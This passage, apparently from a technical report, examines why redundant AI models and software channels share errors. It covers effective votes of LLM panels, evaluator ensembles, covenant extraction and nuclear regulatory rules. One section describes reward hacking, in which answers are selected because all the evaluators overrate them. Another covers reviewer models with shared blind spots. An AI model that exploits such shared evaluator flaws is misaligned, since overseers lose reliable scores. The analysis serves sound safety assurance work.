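3. A panel of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance in step 2 gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ̄, so adding equally correlated models can never take the panel past that number.

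*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, five models would have 1.95 and a hundred would have 2.52. No number of models would have more than about 2.6.

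The majority answer of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

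The 94% figure already makes some allowance for difficult questions. Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that this disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall. Difficulty may explain more than that, because the sentences that divide people are not necessarily the ones that are hard for models. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible where people were divided. But defensible answers can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

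On three other datasets, the panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, and the best single model beat it each time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped, and neither did using only the best model from each of the seven families, which left 1.93 effective votes.

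Results for pairs of models do not determine how often three or more all fail, as Eckhardt and Lee's model showed earlier and Chen proves in general. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions and no pair's errors are correlated, so the formula gives three effective votes. If, on every question, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, then all three fail together on a quarter of questions. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, again with equally likely patterns, they never all fail together.

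### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it, even when the models fail independently. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 87% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right.

Chen tried all 455 trios of 15 models. On the harder questions, the majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. A majority vote also did worse than the best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

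In both studies, identifying the best model required reference answers. Someone without them might still prefer a vote to picking one model at random. Diversity also helps when the models are about equally good. In another of Chen's tests, votes among three different models of similar accuracy beat votes among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Pairing probes on models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

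The φ identity explains why. False agreement is the product of the two error rates plus a term for correlation, and a different family reduces only the second part. In this example, the first model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims:

| Second model | Its error rate | φ | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
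| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

If the model from another family is slightly less accurate, most of the benefit disappears. A more accurate model from the same family does as well as an equally accurate one from a different family.

Differences in accuracy slightly distorted the real comparison. Two of the five families had only one model each, so these less accurate than average models appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs had about one percentage point less false agreement with one type of probe and no less with the other. Rates of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

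### What contradictory claims can reveal

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to put a lower bound on it without that knowledge, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72".

Each model judges the two contradictory claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they have agreed on the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens therefore cannot exceed the rate of false agreement.

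Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. These six contradictions prove that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs, but the real figure is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it doesn't contradict itself. If both models do this, someone who doesn't know whether 61 is larger than 72 can't distinguish their answers from two correct ones. More unlabelled pairs would not help, because the same answers would fit whether both models were right or both were wrong.

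The lower bound is therefore least informative for consistent models. It is zero for a model that never contradicts itself, however often that model is wrong. Contradictions in the models' text answers initially revealed 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models said yes too readily. After the researchers adjusted for that, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the researchers could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of this from contradictions.

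The method also needs at least one claim in each pair to be false. If both are true, the method counts a shared error when two models correctly accept both.

The probes' confidence can help reviewers decide which agreed claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues found that 23% of claims were false in the tenth of agreed claims on which the probes were least confident, compared with 10% of agreed claims picked at random. Errors that the probes share with high confidence remain hard to find this way.

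### Errors that every evaluator shares

The same problem arises when models give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the evaluators. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the evaluator's error. If the true quality were three points lower and every evaluator's error three points higher, every score would be unchanged.

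For example, two evaluators score two answers out of ten:

| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator's score | 8 | 6 |
| Second evaluator's score | 7 | 5 |
| True quality, if the evaluators share no error | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| True quality, if both overrate P and underrate Q by three points | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Both evaluators prefer P, and their scores for each answer differ by one point. P is better if they share no error, but Q is much better if they share the error in the last row. Each evaluator's average error over the two answers is the same in both cases, so knowing those averages would not show which answer is better. Adding a third evaluator with the same error would not show this either.

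Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors they don't share, and averaging reduces those same errors. A panel's average can therefore be fairly accurate even when its members disagree a lot, and members who agree closely can still be badly wrong if they share a large error.

Selecting answers by score makes a shared error more harmful. A system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score tends to keep answers that all the evaluators overrate. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. It resembles an attacker's choice of inputs in the PHP case, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

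Afrin and Shihab used up to five evaluators to score answers to school mathematics problems. A small model supplied 32 candidate answers to each problem. Averaging the scores of five evaluators instead of using one evaluator raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the average. The small model rarely solved the problems, so these results are limited evidence about stronger systems.

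Finding a shared error requires an outside check on quality, such as running a program or asking an expert. That check can also be wrong, as with the human ratings of résumés, and its errors would look like shared mistakes by the evaluators.

### Where agreement works better

Agreement is much better evidence on some tasks than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the same problems without seeing each other's work. All four gave the same answer and were marked wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. On two of those six, the models were right but worded the answer differently from the reference.

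The other four came from shared assumptions. In one, all four models calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the reference answer was 3,536. In another, they gave an energy per mole, while the reference answer was per gram.

A panel is unanimously wrong only when every model fails and they all give the same wrong answer. Suppose four models all fail on the same 10% of questions. If each wrong model has a 50% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, independently of the others, all four give it on 0.6% of questions (0.1 × 0.5⁴). If that chance is 90%, they all give it on 6.6%. Mathematical mistakes can lead to many different numbers, so models that get a mathematical question wrong usually give different answers.

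*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) turns this into a rule. If no wrong answer ever gets more than half of the wrong votes, an answer with more than half of all the votes must be right. But in the study's tests, when the most popular answer was wrong, it typically had about 67% to 75% of the wrong votes, so an answer would need a larger majority to be trusted on this basis.

Multiple-choice questions make it more likely that models' wrong answers will match. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, the four models in the jury study were unanimously wrong on 14.3% of questions. But having options also makes it less likely that every model fails, since some will guess correctly. Chen asked a large group of models the same 79 science questions with and without options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without options, but none that every model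 got wrong with them.

The result for science is less reassuring than six wrong answers in 198 questions would be, because the four models were unanimous on only 26 of those questions. Someone who accepted every unanimous answer would have been wrong 23% of the time, or 15% without the two marking errors.

The record in mathematics is also imperfect. *LLMs as a Jury* elsewhere reports unanimous errors on 0.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, which would be two problems instead of none. On 674 olympiad problems the rate was 4.0%. Some of these may also be marking errors. Even so, the panel was unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right, so agreement is a useful guide there.

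Agreement between different models also tends to be better evidence than one model's agreement with itself. On 30 competition problems, a vote among the four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 answers from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined repeated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time.

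### Four models reading debt contracts

The models in these tests all received a complete question. In practice, other software often decides what the models see and which of their answers count, and this can make every model miss the same things.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used four models to search 15,600 annual reports by US companies for debt covenants with a numerical limit, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. Gun gave every model the same selected passages and instructions, and used the same rules to decide which of their findings to count.

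Gun then changed one rule to count findings in attached loan contracts as well as those in the main report. The share of reports with a covenant limit, originally 20% to 22%, rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The new rule also changed a result that a researcher might publish, reducing the rise in covenant disclosure between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 points to less than 8.

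To find out how often the models were wrong when they agreed, Gun had two other language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of complete reports. They confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four original models had found one, and found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn and adding 50 other known misses, Gun estimated that about 5% of unanimous "no" answers were wrong. Of the reports that had a limit, about one in eight had been missed by all four models.

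A standard statistical method for estimating accuracy from agreement gave a less than 0.01% chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is known, so it counts a shared error as a correct answer.

All 16 misses in the sample came from the shared rules:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The instructions did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
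| The clause was outside the selected passages | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the rules counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| All four models found the limit, but a page break made the software reject their quotations | 1 |

The 5% estimate depends on a broad definition of a covenant limit. Counting only ordinary tests that a borrower must keep meeting gives about 1%. The two readers could also share errors. In a small blind check of 30 clauses, Gun's own labels matched the settled answers on 24 and differed on two, with four left undecided.

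Using different models would probably not have prevented these misses, because the instructions and selection rules acted as a shared specification. When Gun ran two more models on the same passages with the same rules, counting the loan contracts raised each model's rate by 2.8 points and again barely changed how often they disagreed with the others. The readers found the misses only because they checked complete reports on which the models had agreed.

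## Evidence that can support an independence claim

Agreement between versions cannot rule out shared errors, so an independence claim needs other evidence. An assessor can examine what the versions were built from, how often they fail together, why they fail, and where the reference answers came from. Only counts of joint failures can quantify the risk, and for very reliable systems this requires more tests than most projects can run.

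### What went into each version

Most independence claims start with a record of who built each version and what they used. A software bill of materials lists a program's components with their suppliers and version numbers, ideally including components nested inside others. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the datasets and the training software.

These lists are better at proving overlap than at ruling it out. If two products list the same library release, any defect in it is probably in both. If no names match, the products may still share a library under two names, as Treck's customers did, or one that neither supplier knows about. A list may also cover only the supplier's own code. Bills of materials for a WordPress site and a Drupal site would have revealed the weakness they shared in October 2026 only if both lists included PHP.

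*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a different vendor addresses training methods and vendor, but only part of model ancestry. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines an independent checker as one with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

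Training data is harder to compare than software components. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, this requirement has applied since 2 August 2025 and is meant to make datasets, including any copyrighted material in them, more transparent. Companies fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) with details of the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. For scraped websites, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, not individual pages.

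The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline". ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* adds that the Commission took trade secrets and confidential business information into account.

Summaries of two datasets can prove that the datasets overlap, such as when both list the same public dataset, but they rarely show by how much. Suppose both summaries report ten trillion words and list the same news site as a large source. One company may have kept only the site's sports pages and the other only its politics pages, or both may have kept everything. Even complete lists of pages would not show whether the datasets share errors, because different sites may have copied the same false statement.

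A supplier's success with the same precautions on earlier projects adds little support to an independence claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. They say the same difficulty applies to keeping dependence between versions low, so assessors have to estimate that dependence afresh for each system.

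Records of separate development can support a claim that particular common causes, such as a shared library or base model, are absent. They don't show how often the versions will fail together.

### Joint failures on the same inputs

To measure joint failures, testers have to run both versions on the same inputs and record the result for each input, not just the totals. Separate test reports from two suppliers are not enough, because if each classifier failed on 1% of its own supplier's test, the two might fail together on anything from none to 1% of inputs.

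The inputs also have to resemble those the system will receive in use. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is only a stand-in for the real one. Burton also calls for tests that are likely to reveal failures, such as unusual cases. These aims conflict because a test set full of unusual cases no longer represents normal use.

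Testers can reduce the number of tests needed by testing rare conditions separately and weighting each result by how often the condition occurs. Suppose fog makes up 1% of a car's driving, and tests in fog show that two channels fail together on at most one in 1,000 inputs. Fog then contributes at most one joint failure per 100,000 inputs across all driving. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen inputs would take a hundred times as many tests, because only one in a hundred would be foggy. However, the calculation depends on the 1% figure being right, and it covers only the rare conditions that someone thought of.

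Tests of unusual cases are worth running even without access to the model weights, because they can quickly refute a claim of independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found that 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases.

Ghanem proposes a different measure for a model that reviews another model's work. Testers divide the share of the first model's mistakes that the reviewer misses by the share it misses of mistakes planted by someone else. If the reviewer misses 60% of the first model's mistakes and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the two models share blind spots. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. The comparison is fair only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to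 arrange.

### Why the versions failed

Someone has to examine the joint failures to find their causes, because counting them only measures how often they happen. If both versions contain the same defect, the developers can fix it. If different defects show up on the same difficult input, similar inputs will probably cause more joint failures. If the specification left something out, adding a third version built to that specification is unlikely to help.

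Failures that did not coincide are also worth examining. In the grid problem described earlier, the researchers found the common flaw only by reading the code, because different defects can produce identical test results and one defect can produce several patterns of results. Eleven of the 34 faulty programs came from a single small model.

Because a defect in a trained model can't be traced to a faulty line of code, investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. If two classifiers both miss a boat on a trailer, investigators can paste water behind the boat to see whether both were relying on water to recognize boats.

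A shared cause is good evidence against independence, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence for it, because rare defects may not have caused an error yet. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the defects each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new defects, so the tests have to start again after a fix.

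### Where the reference answers come from

A count of joint failures is only as accurate as the reference answers used to identify them. If these answers come from the same labelling process as the training data, the count misses failures caused by mistakes in the labelling instructions, as in the earlier road sign example.

A few such errors limit what any amount of testing can support. If the reference answers contain the same mistake as both versions on one input in 10,000, even a billion tests without a recorded joint failure cannot justify a claim that the versions fail together on only one input in a million. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, so doubts about the testing software and the reference answers had become more important.

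The best reference answers come from people who did not label the training data, do not work for either supplier, and based their instructions on what the system has to do in practice. They should decide on an answer before seeing the versions' outputs. Ghanem warns that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. Tests that need no reference answers, such as checking whether models accept contradictory claims, can prove that some shared errors exist but cannot put an upper limit on how many there are.

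Good labels are expensive. Labeling three million images at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours and cost about €2.3 million at Germany's 2019 minimum wage. A second group could relabel a random sample, including images on which the versions agreed, to estimate how often the first group was wrong.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose two channels handle n test inputs without a joint failure, and the inputs are representative of use and independent of each other. The upper limit on their joint failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 3/n:

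1. If the true joint failure rate is q, the chance of no joint failure in n tests is (1 − q)^n.
2. For small q, this is very close to e^(−qn).
3. When qn = 3, it is 5%. So if q were above 3/n, a clean run of n tests would have had less than a 5% chance.

Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. (The earlier figures of 4.6 million and 4,600 were for 99% confidence.) A single joint failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million tests for the one-in-a-million claim.

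An engineer who assumes independence needs only the smaller number of tests for each channel, or about 3,700 per channel to be 95% sure that both limits hold. The assumption is attractive because engineers can make it instead of running the millions of tests needed to check it.

A test of 3,000 inputs is a weak check on independence. If two channels each fail on one in 1,000 inputs and their failures are correlated with φ = 0.1, the test still has a 74% chance of showing no joint failure.

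The tests also have to be independent of each other, which is easy to overlook with video. A car that drives at 50 km/h and records 25 images a second collects 3 million images in about 33 hours. If only one image every ten metres counts as a new test, those images provide about 167,000 tests, and the limit is one in 56,000 instead of one in a million.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives an example of how a long test can mislead. Three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. By the 3/n rule, that result would support only an upper limit of about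 one joint failure in 290,000 hours, which is far too high to establish independence.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show the independence assumption to be wrong but can never show that it is right for extremely reliable software. Joint failures in an extremely reliable system are so rare that the test will end before anyone sees one, and a system whose joint failures are common enough to observe is not extremely reliable.

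Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion using a different statistical approach. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, that person would need to have almost believed it already. Littlewood and Strigini add that measuring the dependence between versions directly raises the original testing problem again.

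The amount of testing needed to support a reliability claim depends partly on how often the system receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight control system that reads ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to support a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system with the same target that received one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that each test usually takes longer for systems that receive input infrequently, but a protection system that rarely has to act is still much easier to test than one that is always in control.

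*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design for which multiplying probabilities is easier to justify. It pairs a complicated channel with one simple enough that it may have no defects. The two can fail together only if the simple channel has a defect. If the complicated channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has any defect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Difficult inputs cannot make these two numbers depend on each other in the usual way, because the 1% describes the simple channel itself, not the next input. But the assessor still has to justify the 1%, and an image classifier that is known to make mistakes cannot be the simple channel.

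### Training classifiers to fail differently

Automated driving is a good example of why engineers want to avoid direct tests. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, calculated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception system was safe enough. They required automated cars to cause at least ten times fewer deaths than human drivers, and allowed perception errors to cause only part of those deaths. These are their most favourable estimates for a system that fails only if two subsystems fail together:

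| What the testers assume | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how failures overlap | 1.5 trillion |
| φ is 0.01 | 37 billion |
| The subsystems fail independently | 52 million |

Labelling the 1.5 trillion images would cost over €1 trillion, while labelling 52 million is at least conceivable. A correlation of 0.01 makes the test about 700 times as large as it would be under independence. Testers can't just assume that φ is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving it low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

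They then measured φ for small image classifiers on handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 pictures. Pairs of networks trained on the same data had correlations of about 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on CIFAR-10. Giving each network separate training data, a different design and a different way of choosing its starting values lowered these to 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of the reduction came from the separate data.

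The lower correlations did not reduce joint failures, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate. If the two networks in each pair were equally accurate, the published averages imply that both were wrong on about 6.5% of letters with or without separate data. On CIFAR-10, joint failures rose from about 22% to 26% with separate data.

Next, the researchers tried to train two networks to fail differently. Whenever one network chose a wrong answer, they penalised the other for giving that answer a high probability. A mild penalty worked best on letters. It reduced φ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed φ below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

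With five networks, a strong penalty reduced the average correlation partly by making some of the networks much less accurate. One classified only 39% of letters correctly. A developer who looked only at φ would have seen this as an improvement.

The researchers also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how unsure the networks were. In the group of letters where the networks were least sure, the mild penalty reduced φ from 0.44 to 0.07. Gottschalk and colleagues still considered 0.07 too high to treat the failures as independent. In the five groups where the networks were most confident, φ was 0.9 or higher. Some of those shared failures may have been images with wrong labels.

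Even a correlation of 0.07 across all inputs would leave most of the testing problem unsolved. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together about 71 times in a million, instead of once. To keep joint failures to one in a million, each channel could fail only about once in 70,000 inputs. Checking that rate would take about 210,000 tests per channel, compared with 3,000 under independence. That is far fewer than the 3 million needed to test the pair directly, but it assumes φ is already known.

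Different views of the same object helped more than different training. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average correlation was about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw the same letters. The comparison is rough because recognizing digits and recognizing letters are different tasks. A change of angle is also a much smaller difference than that between a camera and a radar. Based on their lowest correlations, Gottschalk and colleagues expected redundancy to reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

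These networks were simple, and better ones could have lower or higher correlations. But the calculations apply to any pair of subsystems, so φ must always be extremely low before developers can skip most of the testing.

### A worked claim about two classifiers

Suppose a bank reads handwritten digits with two classifiers from different suppliers. If they disagree, a clerk reads the digit. Supplier A's classifier is wrong on 1.60% of test images and supplier B's on 0.42%. The bank's safety argument says:

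*The classifiers come from different suppliers and have different designs, so they fail independently. Both will be wrong on only about one digit in 15,000.*

The suppliers and the bank are invented, but the error rates are real. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested two kinds of network on the same 10,000 images. Their published percentages imply these counts:

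| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,823 |
| Only A right | 17 |
| Only B right | 135 |
| Both wrong, same digit | 19 |
| Both wrong, different digits | 6 |

Classifier B misread 42 images, and A was also wrong on 25 of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one. The failure correlation is about 0.30. The independence claim is therefore false, which could not be seen from the separate error rates.

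Even a test with no joint failures in 10,000 images would not have supported the claim, because the upper limit on the joint failure rate would still have been about one in 3,300. Supporting a rate of one in 15,000 would take about 45,000 images without a joint failure.

The argument has other gaps. Both networks learned from the same 60,000 images, which accurate AI bills of materials for the two networks would have shown. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so they may not resemble the bank's own forms. The reference answers also came from that collection rather than from an independent source. Nobody has examined the 25 shared failures. Some may be digits that people can't read, while others may come from a style of handwriting that the training images lacked.

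The evidence does support a weaker claim. On digits like those in the test, scored against the test's reference answers, the two classifiers give the same wrong digit no more than about 28 times in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The measured rate was 19 in 10,000, while B alone gave 42 wrong answers in 10,000. Comparing the two classifiers therefore catches 23 of B's 42 mistakes, but the clerk has to read 158 digits in every 10,000, including 135 that B read correctly.

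That may be a good trade, but the bank should compare it with sending the clerk the 158 digits on which B is least confident. If that catches more than 23 mistakes, the bank doesn't need a second classifier.

Suppose supplier A then replaces its classifier with a much better one that is wrong on only 0.39% of images. Doran and Reif's results include such a pair, in which both networks are of the type that B uses. Both networks were wrong on the same 27 images, up from 25 with the old pair, and they chose the same wrong digit on 24 of them, up from 19. These increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the fourfold drop in joint failures that multiplying the error rates would predict. The clerk would have much less work, since the classifiers would disagree on only 30 images instead of 158.

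The bank therefore has to measure the pair again whenever either supplier updates its model, as Ghanem also recommends, even if the supplier can show that the new model is more accurate. The bank also needs new bills of materials, because the supplier may have changed the base model or added training data that the other supplier already uses. The repeat test should include new images, because a supplier that has seen the old ones may have trained on them.

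## Independence claims under nuclear, aviation and automotive safety rules

The bank can check its claim by running both classifiers on tens of thousands of forms. Engineers can rarely do the same for two reactor protection systems or two flight computers, because these must fail together far less often, usually too rarely for testing to confirm. The safety rules for reactors, aircraft and cars therefore rely mostly on other evidence, and they differ in how much credit they give it.

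### What nuclear regulators accept from diverse software

Nuclear regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries share a common position on reactor safety software. They all agreed to its requirements and use it in their own reviews, though it isn't law. The current edition is *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026).

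The task force considers it extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate that systems are totally independent. It accepts the weaker claim that the plant will still perform its safety function despite some limited dependence, even if nobody knows exactly how much.

Suppose a plant has two computer systems, either of which can shut down the reactor, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two probabilities gives one joint failure in 100 million demands. The task force calls this a particular case, because the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000. Applicants have to justify their figure with engineering arguments, calculations for the extreme cases and cautious assumptions.

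The task force treats with "extreme caution" any claim that a single system has a failure probability below one in 10,000. It also does not let applicants combine weak systems to reach a high reliability. Four systems that each fail once in ten demands would fail together once in 10,000 if they were independent, but the task force does not accept them as a substitute for one system that fails once in 10,000 demands.

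Applicants who use diverse software must justify their design against a list of 15 practices, such as separate teams, different compilers and different operating systems. The task force puts particular weight on functional diversity, in which the systems work from different measurements. For example, one might shut down the reactor when the temperature is too high and the other when the pressure is too high. This goes further than having two teams write the same program, because the teams solve different problems. But the systems still share code if they run on the same operating system or use the same model of sensor with built-in software.

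Applicants must also analyse whatever the systems still have in common, including compilers and test methods. For a claim of very high reliability, the task force recommends using different methods at every stage of development. If there is any exception, it recommends a weaker claim but doesn't say how much weaker.

Another of its suggestions is to give redundant copies of a program different variable names, memory locations or orders of execution. This may help with defects that depend on timing or memory contents, but it would not have helped with the flight plan that stopped both UK air traffic systems in 2023, because the error was in the search that both copies carried out.

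### How the US regulator treats common cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts by assuming that the redundant parts of a digital system could all fail together. Its predecessor asked reactor makers to look for such failures as early as 1969. The NRC set a policy for digital systems in 1993 and broadened it in 2023 to allow more risk-based arguments. Its staff apply that policy using *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

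According to the NRC, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but engineers can work out what they would do to the plant. The policy has four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough layers of defence and enough diversity to deal with common cause failures.
2. The applicant analyses each such failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk calculation or both.
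3. The applicant shows that each failure is reasonably prevented, that something else limits its effects, or that it adds little risk.
4. The control room has separate displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

An applicant can use diversity to exclude a failure from further analysis only if each part of the system can perform the safety function by itself. The parts also must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could stop them all from performing that function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. A method exists for scoring how diverse a design is, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification.

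Testing can also rule out a failure if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is realistic only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations, which would take 17 minutes to test at 1,000 tests a second. Testing every sequence of two combinations at that rate would take 35 years. The number of possible inputs to a classifier of small CIFAR-10 pictures has about 7,400 digits.

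If a failure remains possible, the applicant can rely on another system or an operator to handle it. The backup can do a different job and need not meet the standards for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough and unlikely to fail for the same reason. Manual controls, for example, should connect to the plant beyond the point where the digital failure could block their signals.

The applicant can also show that the failure adds little risk even if it is assumed to be certain. Suppose a plant needs a digital function once in 1,000 years, and without it the other equipment and the operators would fail to prevent core damage one time in 2,000. If the function always failed, it would add one case of core damage every two million years. That is below the NRC's limit of one in a million years for core damage, though the applicant must also meet a limit for large early releases of radiation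 and show adequate safety margins.

This calculation is valid even if the digital channels do not fail independently, provided that the estimate of how well everything else would work is sound. If the operators' displays take their data from the failed system, the figure of one in 2,000 is too optimistic, so the NRC requires applicants to account for such connections.

The NRC also asks about systems that act when they shouldn't. If one part of an emergency cooling system starts and the display wrongly shows that all of it has started, operators may take longer to respond than if none of it had started. A pair of channels that looks safe because either one can act alone may therefore create a different hazard.

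### Redundancy when one channel is an AI model

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) gives the joint views of the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The regulators expect redundancy, diversity and physical separation to remain useful, and they warn that an AI system used at several reactors could cause failures at all of them. The paper sets no requirements and is not official guidance.

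The regulators also say that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. Testers can measure how often a model is wrong on a given set of inputs, but the regulators doubt that existing checks can quantify all of its errors. Even if the channels are independent, an engineer needs a failure probability for each one to calculate the probability that they all fail together.

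They suggest getting reliability from the system around the model instead, for instance by adding the simplest technology that can prevent harm. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK regulator, explains that this is difficult because if a conventional program could do the model's job, the operator would probably already be using it. A conventional backup that does the same job is unlikely to exist, so control will usually have to pass to a person.

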